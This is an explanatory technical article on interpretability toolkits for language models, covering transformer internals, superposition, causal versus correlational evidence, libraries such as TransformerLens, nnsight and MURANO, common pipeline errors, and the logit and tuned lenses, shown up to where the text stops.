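# Toolkits that combine several methods to inspect the inside of language models

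## What is inside a language model and why one measurement is not enough

An interpretability toolkit is a software package that combines several methods for examining what happens inside a language model between input and output. It may translate internal numbers into words, record which parts of the model respond to which inputs, train small classifiers on those recordings, or alter a number partway through the calculation and measure how the output changes. *MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026), for example, joins operations from five areas of research in one pipeline. Each method is a "modality" in the medical imaging sense, meaning a kind of measurement, such as X-ray or ultrasound. The word does not refer here to models that handle pictures or sound.

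Developers need such tools because nobody writes a language model's program by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Training produces a very large collection of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the model can list them all and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

### The parts of a transformer

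Almost every current language model is a transformer, a neural-network design from 2017. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector, together with information about the token's place in the text, is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a running total that every later part of the model takes as input and adds to. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the whole computation this way. Each layer performs two additions, where h stands for the residual stream:

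h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Since each layer only adds to the vector, the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier parts. Researchers say a part "reads from" the stream when it takes h as input and "writes to" it when it adds its output.

The attention block moves information between token positions. It has several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes three short vectors, the query, the key and the value. To score how much position i should take from an earlier position j, the head multiplies the query at i with the key at j, entry by entry, and sums the results. It does this for every earlier position and for i itself, then rescales the scores and turns them into weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by a matrix, and adds the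 result to the stream at i. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers have tried many of these methods, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in total.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are the neurons. The block then multiplies them by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Broadly, heads route information and MLPs transform it or retrieve facts, though Barez and colleagues present this as a tendency and not a rule.

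A model's weights are the entries of its matrices, such as an attention head's query matrix. Training fixes them, and they stay the same for every input. Activations, such as the attention pattern a head produces on a given sentence, are the values the model computes from its weights and a particular input, so they change with the input.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the model uses them to draw the next token.

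### A task for the later measurements

Later sections often return to one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). For example, the correct continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Choosing the name that appears only once solves the task. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

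Suppose the logits at the last token are 16.0 for "Mary", 12.5 for "John" and 15.0 for "the" (invented numbers). The logit difference is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one:

16.0 − 12.5 = 3.5

Softmax turns a logit difference of 3.5 into a probability ratio of e^3.5, or about 33, so the model gives "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John". If the vocabulary contained only "Mary", "the" and "John", their probabilities would be 72%, 26% and 2%. If the logit of "the" then rose to 17.0, the probability of "Mary" would drop to 27%, but the logit difference between the names would still be 3.5. Researchers like this measure because changes to other tokens' logits don't affect it. However, it doesn't detect a component that raises the logits of both names equally, perhaps because the grammar calls for a person at that point.

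Wang and colleagues found that, over 100,000 real prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one. It scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time and gave it an average probability of 49%.

Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, a researcher can also split the logit difference into contributions from different components. The 3.5 might consist of +2.4 from one head, −0.9 from another and +2.0 from everything else. A normalisation step just before the unembedding rescales the whole vector, so the split works only if the researcher holds the scale fixed.

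### Features and superposition

Some neurons respond to one thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Many researchers therefore look for features, meaning directions in activation space that each stand for one describable property. A direction can correspond to a single neuron or involve many. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect features to line up with individual coordinates, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. But in MLP layers, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect features to line up with neurons.

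Researchers do not agree on the definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature must both predict the presence of a concept and affect the model's behaviour. A direction that only correlates with a concept would not qualify.

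Elhage and colleagues also proposed that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, their term for a model representing more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

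The arithmetic is easy to follow when the feature directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Storing a set of features means adding up their directions. Reading one back means taking the dot product of the stored vector and that feature's direction, subtracting a threshold of 0.31, and setting any negative result to zero. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes storage as x = Wf and the readout as ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions and, in this example, b = −0.31.

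| Feature | Direction | Product, only feature 1 present | Readout | Product, features 1 and 3 present | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

The scheme works when only feature 1 is present. The other directions pick up some interference, but the threshold removes it, and the readout recovers feature 1 at somewhat reduced strength. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the readout misses both and reports feature 2, which is absent. No readout of this one vector could be sure of the answer, because directions 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times direction 2. The network can tolerate this if such collisions are rare. If each feature is independently present on 10% of inputs,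 features 1 and 3 occur together on 1% of them. Real models also have far more than two dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

In this example, the first coordinate is nonzero for all five features, so recording that "neuron" alone does not identify any of them. Even a measurement along a feature's exact direction can register that feature when it is absent.

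It is still a hypothesis that large language models work like this. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with no shortage of neurons. They also note that the feature dictionaries researchers use to undo superposition can produce sensible-looking features even where there is no superposition.

### Four questions

On the IOI prompt, a researcher who wants to know how the model arrives at "Mary" has at least four things to find out.

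- What information is present? Somewhere in the activations there may be a trace of the fact that "John" has occurred twice.
- Where does it sit? The trace may appear at one token position and not another, or only after a certain layer, or in the output of one particular head.
- Does the model use it? Later parts may depend on the trace or ignore it.
- How does it travel? The second "John" stands several tokens before the end, and the prediction takes place at the end. Some chain of parts has to carry the information across.

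Correlational evidence comes from running the model on many inputs, without changing its computation, and recording which activations occur with which properties of the input or output. It can show that information is present and where. Causal evidence comes from changing something inside the model and observing what happens to the output. It is needed to show whether the model uses the information. It is also needed to show whether information moves from one part of the model to another, since two parts can be active one after the other without either affecting the other.

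The difference between presence and use affects how to interpret a classifier's accuracy. Suppose the right name came first in every test prompt, as "Mary" does above. A classifier trained on the activations could then find the right answer by detecting the first name in the sentence, and its high accuracy would be little evidence of how the model solves the task. Even if a classifier detects the intended property, the model may not use that property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites evidence that models encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require.

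*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both kinds of mismatch in one experiment on image models that count objects. In the final layer, classifiers could read the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the activations flipped the prediction, although classifiers recovered little about the count there. The intervention alone would show that a token matters, but not whether it carries the count or only some intermediate signal.

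Causal claims themselves come in two strengths that are easy to confuse. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is gone. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when only that component is left working. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the component ÷ performance of the intact model)

sufficiency = performance with only the component ÷ performance of the intact model

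Suppose a model's performance, measured by logit difference, is 3.5 when the model is intact, 3.15 when one head is removed, and 2.8 when that head is kept and all the others are disabled. The head's necessity is 0.1 (the fraction of performance lost without it) and its sufficiency is 0.8 (the fraction that remains when it is the only head). Someone who ran only the first test would call the head unimportant. More likely, other heads can do the same job, and Wang and colleagues found such backup heads in GPT-2 small. Conversely, an early component that everything later depends on can have a necessity near 1 and a sufficiency near 0. Both scores need a baseline because disabling enough of any model will break it, so Barez and colleagues recommend repeating each test on the same number of randomly chosen components.

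### What brain science contributes, and where it misleads

Neuroscientists have dealt with the same split in their evidence for much longer than model researchers have. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) compare the methods of the two fields, which match closely.

A model's weights correspond to anatomy, showing which connections exist and therefore what could influence what. Knowing the connections explains less than one might hope. Biologists have mapped all the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues note that the map was not enough to explain the worm's behaviour.

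Recording brain activity corresponds to collecting a model's activations. Researchers can compare brain scans of a person looking at faces with scans of the same person looking at objects, and pick out the regions that respond more to faces. A statistical method called multi-voxel pattern analysis goes further and decodes what the person is seeing or doing from the pattern of activity. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls it essentially equivalent to the linear probe, the small classifier that model researchers train on activations. Its results need the same caution as a probe's because, in mice, He and colleagues report that researchers can decode many kinds of information from neurons all over the brain, including places where the information has no demonstrated effect on behaviour.

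Ablation removes a component's contribution to a model, and corresponds to a lesion in the brain. Since Broca's work in 1861, neurologists have linked the site of brain damage to the abilities a patient loses. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) contrasts activity measures, which show which regions take part in a task, with lesions, which show which regions the task requires. The most convincing pattern is a double dissociation, in which damage to region A impairs function X but not Y, and damage to region B impairs Y but not X. A single dissociation is weaker evidence, because one function may be more fragile than the other.

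Researchers have applied this reasoning to language models almost unchanged. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) describes how AlKhamissi and colleagues used a contrast from brain scanning to find language-selective units in models, then ablated those units and found that performance on language tasks fell. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for something close to a double dissociation between Chinese and English in 17 models. Ablating Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but in 12 of them, ablating English-selective neurons had no measurably greater effect on English than on Chinese. A test that combined the two comparisons was positive in all 17, so there is some separation, but a researcher who had ablated only the Chinese-selective neurons would have greatly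 overestimated it. The study chose its neurons by estimating how much a change in each would affect the model's error. It warns that choosing the most active neurons gives a different selection, since a neuron can be highly active for a language without affecting how well the model handles it.

*LLM-MRI Python module*, by Costa, Figenio and colleagues, describes a package named by analogy with medical scanning. It runs a set of labelled documents, such as true and fake news articles, through a model and records the activations of the feedforward (MLP) layers. It compresses each layer's activations to two dimensions and divides the result into a grid of regions, for example 10 by 10. The user can see which regions each category of document activates. The package also draws a graph that links regions in neighbouring layers and weights each link by the number of documents that activated both.

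The package only records activity. If fake and true articles occupy different cells, the model's activations differ between the two sets, possibly because of topic or style, but the map cannot show whether the difference affects what the model does next. The graph's links record only that two regions were active for the same documents. Reading them as routes along which information flows would be a more serious mistake than overinterpreting the map, because testing a route requires an intervention and the package performs none.

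Researchers have more access to the inside of a language model than to the inside of a brain. Technical and ethical limits restrict what neuroscientists can observe or alter, and neurons can respond differently when the same experiment is repeated. Someone with a model's weights can record every activation on every token. They can also rerun an input and get the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. This is because the only random step is normally drawing the next token, and the experimenter can fix that draw. Comparing an intact run with an altered one can therefore isolate the effect of a single change. Researchers can also copy an activation from one run into another, which He and colleagues describe as often infeasible in brains.

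Experimenters can also reverse lesions in a model and choose when they take effect, which they cannot do with a stroke patient's brain damage. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes disabling sets of attention heads so that models' output resembled the speech of people with two forms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The experimenters then restored the heads while the model read the prompt and disabled them only while it wrote its answer. The impairment vanished in 53 of 54 cases, so the damage had acted almost entirely during reading.

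Only people who have the weights get these advantages. When a company offers its model solely through an online interface, outsiders have little more access to it than they would to a brain, and in some respects less. He and colleagues raise a further doubt about looking for "regions" in models at all. Learning in the brain may depend more on local signals than training in artificial networks does. This could make brains more modular, in which case it would be harder to locate a function in a particular part of a model than in a particular part of a brain.

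## How toolkits join separate methods

Interpretability software is usually built on Transformers, a Hugging Face library that contains the code for most openly available language models. Transformers runs a model and returns the logits, but reading or changing most of the intermediate activations takes extra code, which access libraries such as TransformerLens, nnsight, pyvene and nnterp provide. Single-purpose libraries each add one method. SAELens trains and loads feature dictionaries, which are learned sets of features used to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few of them. Captum scores how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. An integrating toolkit calls both kinds of library and converts the output of one method into input for the next.

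A single measurement may pass through several packages. MURANO loads models through nnterp, which wraps nnsight, which wraps the Hugging Face code. It gets its dictionaries from SAELens and its probes from scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library. A change in any of these can alter a result even if the researcher's script stays the same.

### Hooks

Most of these methods need access to the model's internals while it is running, and they usually get it through a hook. A hook is a function that the user attaches to a named point in the model and that runs whenever the computation reaches that point. For example, a researcher could use a hook to get the residual stream of GPT-2 small at the start of layer 5 (counting from zero) while the model processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

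1. The researcher writes a function that takes an array of numbers and may return another array of the same shape.
2. They attach it to the chosen point, which TransformerLens names `blocks.5.hook_in`.
3. They run the prompt, and its 14 tokens pass through layers 0 to 4 as usual.
4. At the named point, the library calls the function with the current activations, which are 14 vectors of 768 numbers each.
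5. If the function only stores a copy, the run continues unchanged. If it returns different numbers, layers 5 to 11 compute from those instead.
6. The library detaches the function, which would otherwise act on the next run as well.

Many methods differ mainly in what the hook function does with the activations. It can store a copy, which provides the recordings that probes and dictionaries need. It can also return zeros (ablation), the original vectors with a chosen direction added (steering), or vectors from a run on another prompt (activation patching). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) similarly describes TransformerLens's hooks as a way to cache, modify, remove or replace activations during a run. Because these methods share a mechanism, one package can offer them all without much duplicated code.

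nnsight has a different surface. Users write ordinary lines of code inside a tracing block, and the library carries them out as the model runs. NDIF's *nnsight* package page also lists gradients with respect to internal values, which estimate how much the output would change if an activation changed very slightly.

### Running the original model or a copy of it

Until 2026, TransformerLens and nnsight gave access to different things. TransformerLens had its own implementation of the transformer, and its maintainers had to map every supported architecture (a model family's particular arrangement of parts) into it. Interpretability code then worked the same way on all of them, but support for new models came slowly, and any difference from the Hugging Face version could introduce a bug.

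TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page documents a small divergence in Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of several alternative MLP blocks. A tiny numerical error can send a token to a different block, which produces a much larger error. With Mixtral running in half precision, the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. Errors of that size are negligible compared with a logit difference of 3.5, but they are significant when measuring a component that has very little effect.

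nnsight instead wraps the original model, and TransformerLens now does so too. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced the change on 17 April. A new loading system called TransformerBridge keeps the Hugging Face implementation and adds an adapter for each architecture, which attaches hooks at uniformly named points. It launched with support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models, although Larson calls the support for some newer designs, such as state-space models, a rough proof of concept. A test suite compares each adapter's output with that of the underlying model.

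Descriptions of TransformerLens as a reimplementation therefore no longer apply to new code. The old loader, HookedTransformer, still works, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* page marks it as deprecated and due for removal in the next major version.

nnsight works with any PyTorch model (PyTorch is the framework in which most of these models run), but leaves each architecture's own component names in place. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, addresses this with a thin layer that renames the components of more than 50 model variants to a common scheme. When it loads a model, nnterp also runs several tests. It checks that outputs have the expected shapes, that each set of attention weights adds up to 1, and that an intervention really changes the output. Dumas describes these as sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness.

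Other access libraries make different compromises. In pyvene, the user declares an intervention as a configuration instead of writing hook code. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) reports that pyvene's developer created a version that runs on nnsight. *vLLM-Lens* is a plugin for vLLM, an engine for running large models quickly. Its developers found it less flexible out of the box than existing alternatives but 8 to 44 times faster on a single graphics processor, though they expected a planned version of nnsight to close that speed gap.

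### MURANO's pipeline

Makou and colleagues divide an experiment into five phases. A researcher loads a model and prompts, records activations, attributes the model's behaviour to particular components, intervenes on those components, and evaluates the change. A pipeline is an ordered list of steps and may skip or repeat phases.

The steps in MURANO exchange results through a shared container of named results. For example, one step stores the prompts under `prompts`. A logit lens step, which turns hidden states into ranked vocabulary tokens, reads that entry and stores its result under `logit_lens`. Each step declares which entries it reads and writes. Before running a step, MURANO checks that its inputs exist and have the declared types. Users can also check a whole pipeline before running it, but that check assumes the container starts out empty.

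These checks catch steps that are connected incorrectly, but they have gaps. MURANO does not verify that a step's output has the type the step declared. If two steps write to the same name, the user gets a warning and the later result replaces the earlier one. When saving, MURANO skips any result it has no routine for storing. Type checks also don't detect flaws in an experiment's design. For example, if the right name comes first in every IOI prompt, the prompts still have the correct type and the pipeline runs without errors or warnings.

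The toolkit also needs a way to tell one step which component another step found. It does this with addresses such as `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1`:

| Part of the address | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `L5` | layer 5 |
| `self_attn` | the attention block |
| `h3` | head 3 |
| `Q` | the query vector |
| `@p-1` | the last token position |

One step can rank attention heads and store the addresses of the highest-ranked ones in a list, from which an ablation step can read its targets. However, only path patching, which tests the connection between a sending and a receiving component, currently uses the query, key or value part of an address. Other operations that take addresses reject that part. The recording step takes separate arguments for layer, module and position instead of an address.

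In one case study, Makou and colleagues built a chain of steps that finds and uses a feature for California in Gemma 2 2B Instruct, a small Google model. The first step ran six sentences containing the word "California" through the model and encoded the activations with an existing feature dictionary. A helper function then ranked eight candidate features by their average activation on the California tokens. Another step listed the output tokens that each candidate promoted, and the researchers chose the first candidate whose top three tokens were all variants of "California". The last step added that feature's direction to the model's activations while the model generated text. The core code took 13 statements, compared with 24 when written directly with SAELens. For a different task, replacing the output of every attention head in turn, the code took 17 statements, compared with 35 with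 nnsight. Makou and colleagues caution that these counts do not measure usability.

They also compared MURANO with seven other packages on seven kinds of operation, using documentation they checked in August 2026.

| Package | Direct interface | Needs the user's own code or a companion package | No support found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MURANO | all seven | none | none |
| TransformerLens | recording, attribution, patching, attention | steering, dictionaries, probing | none |
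| nnsight | recording, patching | attribution, attention, steering, dictionaries, probing | none |
| pyvene | recording, patching, steering, dictionaries | attention, probing | attribution |
| SAELens | recording, dictionaries | attribution, patching, attention, steering | probing |
| EasyEdit2 | steering, dictionaries | recording | attribution, patching, attention, probing |
| nnterp | recording, attribution, patching, steering | attention, dictionaries, probing | none |
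| Neuronpedia | recording, steering, dictionaries, probing | attribution | patching, attention |

The comparison is useful as an index, but MURANO's own developers chose the categories. It covers which features each toolkit documents, not how well they work. It also leaves out CircuitKIT and Interpreto, the two integrating toolkits closest to MURANO. The developers of both have published their own comparisons with different columns, and in each one their own package has the fullest row. The marks also depend on how the categories are defined. Neuronpedia gets no mark for attention because the category means recording or editing a head's attention weights, although Neuronpedia announced in April 2026 that its users could trace circuits through attention.

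### Other ways to combine methods

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a narrower toolkit for finding circuits, testing them and using them to modify a model. The toolkit connects these stages through one type of saved record, called CircuitScores, which holds the task, the model's name, the discovery algorithm and its settings, the level of detail, and a score for each component. All 13 discovery algorithms produce this record, and every later module reads it. A researcher can therefore save a circuit and try removing 10%, 30% or 50% of the model's components without repeating the search, or change the algorithm without rewriting the test.

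This design only accepts findings expressed as one score per component. It cannot hold a ranked list of words from a lens, whereas MURANO's container can hold any kind of result.

CircuitKIT also helps prepare data, a task many packages leave to the user. Most circuit-finding algorithms need pairs of prompts, one clean and one altered so that the answer changes. The user can write templates that fill these pairs from spreadsheet columns, or have the software create the altered version, for example by swapping a name for another of the same type. Before any compute-intensive step, the software grades the dataset green, yellow or red, based on criteria such as whether the model answers correctly often enough and whether each answer is a single token.

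CircuitKIT supports fewer models for modification than for analysis. It can analyse any model that TransformerLens 2.x loads, because hooks standardise the activations. Pruning or editing a model's weights also requires an entry that maps its component names to weight matrices. Seth and colleagues provide entries for Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, Phi, GPT-2 and Falcon, and used the first three in their experiments. Version 1.0.0 did not yet support TransformerLens 3, though they planned to add it. CircuitKIT's licence allows free research use but prohibits commercial use.

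The *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier design from Meta, starts from a single prediction and traces it backwards from the final layer. At each step, it estimates how much each attention connection and MLP block contributed to the vector it added to, and keeps only those above a threshold. The tool displays the result as a graph. Clicking on a connection shows which heads are responsible, and clicking on an MLP block shows the neurons that contributed most. From either view, users can open a list of the tokens that the component promotes or suppresses. In one example, a small model was predicting the end year of a war that began in 1732, and the display showed an MLP block in layer 10 promoting numbers above 32.

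Researchers need such a filter because large models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, most of them irrelevant to a given prediction. Tufanov and colleagues report that the tool is about 100 times as fast as typical patching methods, because it calculates contributions from one run instead of intervening on each part in turn. Because the tool does not intervene, its graph is not a causal test. A component can add a large vector that later layers cancel or do not use. The tool also drops components below the threshold from everything the user looks at next. The published version supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2, and its developers tested it on models of up to 30 billion parameters.

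Interpreto combines an explanation in terms of the input with one in terms of the model's interior. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, describe two modules. The attribution module scores each input word's importance to a prediction, either by altering the input and measuring the effect or by using gradients. The concept module works in four steps:

1. It splits the model at a chosen layer and collects activations from a dataset.
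2. It learns a set of recurring patterns in them, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, the commonest kind of feature dictionary.
3. It labels each pattern, often by asking another language model.
4. It estimates how much each pattern affects the output.

Poché and colleagues illustrate the pairing with a user debugging an emotion classifier. The highlighted words look reasonable, yet the classifier is often wrong. The user switches to the concept module, whose results suggest that "fear" and "sadness" are not well separated. After further checks, the user finds that two data sources number the emotions differently.

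In this example, the user connects the two modules. Interpreto does not yet calculate which input words activate which concept. Its developers plan to add that and probes, but not circuit methods. Interpreto is a Python package released under the permissive MIT licence.

tdhook's *Methods* page shows yet another combination. This library offers input attribution, steering and probes together with measures of how many dimensions a set of activations occupies and how similar two sets are.

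### Hosted tools

Neuronpedia is a website where users can explore models without running them. The 2026 menu on its *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* page includes steering, circuit tracing, evaluations of feature dictionaries, and two newer methods for turning hidden states into words. Users can upload their own circuit graphs, but only for a model that has an entry on the site, so they may have to create that entry first. Some tools also need preparation for each model. For example, the Jacobian lens must be fitted to each model separately, according to Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* page.

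The site increasingly uses the same components as the toolkits. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced collaborations with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the nnsight team. The nnsight team also offers a service for running nnsight experiments on remote machines, which helps researchers whose own hardware cannot hold a large model.

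The packages differ most in what they leave to the user:

| Toolkit | Methods joined | Models supported | What the user must still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 3 | recording, patching, ablation, attribution to components | 48 architectures and about 9,000 models at launch | code for probes and steering, and feature dictionaries |
| nnsight | reading and changing activations, gradients | any PyTorch model | the model's own component names, and code for most methods |
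| MURANO | lens, recording, attribution, attention analysis, probes, dictionaries, patching, ablation, steering | Hugging Face models that nnterp supports, varying by operation | prompts, labels, a trained dictionary, and a scoring rule for generated text |
| CircuitKIT | circuit discovery, circuit tests, pruning, editing, steering, fine-tuning | models in TransformerLens 2.x, with fewer for weight changes | a dataset with answers, and usually altered prompts or templates for them |
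| LM Transparency Tool | contribution graph, attention maps, neuron contributions, lens | GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2, with others by extension | a sentence, a threshold, and any causal test |
| Interpreto | input attribution, concept discovery, concept labels, concept importance | Hugging Face text models for classification and generation | a dataset, usually a model to write labels, and the link from words to concepts |
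| Neuronpedia | feature browsing, steering, lenses, circuit graphs | models with an entry on the site | a hypothesis, and data for models not yet on the site |

### Errors at the joins

Methods that each work correctly can still give a wrong answer when combined, often without an error message. The simplest problem is that component names differ between models. The list of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in LLaMA, so a script written for one fails visibly on the other. Dumas reports a worse problem, which began with version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library. Layers in Qwen and Llama models had previously returned a tuple, a group of items with the activations first, but now returned the activations alone. A script that asked for the first item used to get the activations for every prompt in the batch. After the update, the same line would select only the first prompt, without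 raising an error. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments, and that nnterp's loading tests caught it on the first day.

Many methods compare paired prompts by subtracting the activations of one from those of the other at each position, which causes trouble when the prompts differ in length. If the altered prompt replaces "Mary" with a name that the tokenizer splits in two, every later token shifts by one position, and the method compares "John" with "and" at the fourth position. The difference may be large, but it has nothing to do with who receives the drink. By default, CircuitKIT drops such pairs. In a study of refusals, it discarded 69 of 334 rows, about a fifth. The resulting circuit describes only the requests whose prompts matched in length, which may not be typical. CircuitKIT can instead add neutral tokens to the question in the altered prompt, which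 keeps more pairs but changes what the model reads.

Even "the last token" can be ambiguous. To process prompts of different lengths together, software pads the shorter ones. If the padding goes on the right, position −1 in a short prompt is padding instead of the word "to". Makou and colleagues therefore located the last real token of each prompt separately in their IOI experiment. The answer token must also be specified exactly, because GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Mary" with and without a leading space, and each has its own logit.

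Errors from normalisation are harder to notice. Section 1 split a logit difference of 3.5 into +2.4, −0.9 and +2.0 by holding the final scale fixed. Suppose the contributions before normalisation were 24, −9 and 20, and the scale was 10. A tool that normalised each part separately, with scales of 3, 2 and 9, would give 8.0, −4.5 and 2.2, which add up to 5.7 instead of 3.5. MURANO's attribution step freezes the scale and reports the gap between the sum of the parts and the true total.

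An ablation normally lets the scale adjust, so its result may differ from an attribution that froze the scale. With the scale frozen, removing the first part should leave 1.1. If the removal lowers the scale to 9.5, the unchanged remainder gives 11 ÷ 9.5, or about 1.16. The gap is small in this example, and it arises even if no later component reacts to the removal.

Normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called its gain. TransformerLens used to merge the gains from the final normalisation into the unembedding matrix when it loaded a model, so researchers could multiply a component's output by that matrix directly. Version 3 leaves the weights unchanged by default. The TransformerLens migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour and tells users whose analysis depends on the old processing to switch it back on.

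A comparison of components' contributions should include the gain on each coordinate. Suppose component A writes 3 to one coordinate and component B writes 1 to another, both coordinates count equally towards "Mary" over "John", and their gains are 0.5 and 3. Leaving aside the common scale, A contributes 1.5 and B contributes 3. A script that ignores the gains gives 3 and 1, which wrongly ranks A above B.

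Labels can fail in a way that checks on names or shapes would not detect. Poché and colleagues learned 20 concepts from 100 news articles and had a language model name them. The first ten labels included "Entity Names", "Entity References" and "Named Entity Indicators". The inspected model might make these distinctions, the dictionary might have split one concept into several, or the labelling model might have written vague labels. They acknowledge that there is no established way to tell which stage is at fault when a concept makes no sense.

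Finally, the same word can mean different things in two tools. CircuitKIT can score an MLP block at either of two points. The default is where the block reads from and writes to the residual stream, so an "MLP neuron" is one coordinate of that stream. CircuitKIT can instead score the block's hidden units after the nonlinear function, which are what most researchers mean by "neurons". GPT-2 small has 768 neurons per layer under the first setting and 3,072 under the second. The reason for expecting features to line up with neurons applies only to the hidden units. "Neuron 500 in layer 5" exists under both settings, so a script that takes this index from one and ablates it under the other will run normally but remove the wrong unit.

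## Translating hidden states into words

A hidden state is the residual stream vector at one layer and one token position, and people can't interpret it directly. A lens turns this vector into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, and some newer methods turn it into sentences. Unlike probes, these methods don't need a labelled dataset for each concept, so researchers often start with them.

### The logit lens

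A model normally applies its final normalisation and unembedding only after the last layer. In 2020, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed applying them to an earlier hidden state h:

softmax(W_U LN(h))

Here LN is the final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and it shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The logit lens requires no training.

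Software usually displays the results as a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token position. This invented grid covers the end of the IOI prompt:

| After layer | "gave" | "a" | "drink" | "to" | "Mary" minus "John" at "to" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (output) | her | ring | to | Mary | 3.5 |
| 9 | her | gift | to | Mary | 2.1 |
| 7 | up | gift | and | the | 0.2 |
| 4 | up | lot | ers | be | 0.1 |
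| 1 | aways | priori | ware | ld | −0.1 |

Each cell contains the top-ranked next token, so the correct entry in the "drink" column is "to". Reading up a column shows a prediction forming at one position. In the "to" column, "Mary" reaches first place between layers 7 and 9, so a researcher might search layers 8 and 9 for the heads that bring the name to the final position. The grid doesn't identify those heads. It also omits every token below first place. After layer 7, "Mary" and "John" might rank second and third with nearly equal scores, which would mean that the model had narrowed the answer to two names but not yet to one.

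*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer Google model, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers in its display give continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

Early layers often produce nonsense because training fits the unembedding to the last layer's output vectors. Layer 5 doesn't have to represent "spider" with the same direction as layer 33. Since each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, the directions match fairly well near the end of the model, but less well in earlier layers. The information may also not be there yet, since the first hidden states contain little beyond the identity of the current token, and readers can't tell from a nonsense cell which explanation applies.

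### The tuned lens

The tuned lens tries to correct the mismatch by learning a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

softmax(W_U LN(Ah + b))

The logit lens is the special case in which A leaves h unchanged and b is zero. To train A and b, researchers run the model on ordinary text and compare the lens's probabilities with the model's final ones. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical, and adjust A and b to reduce it.

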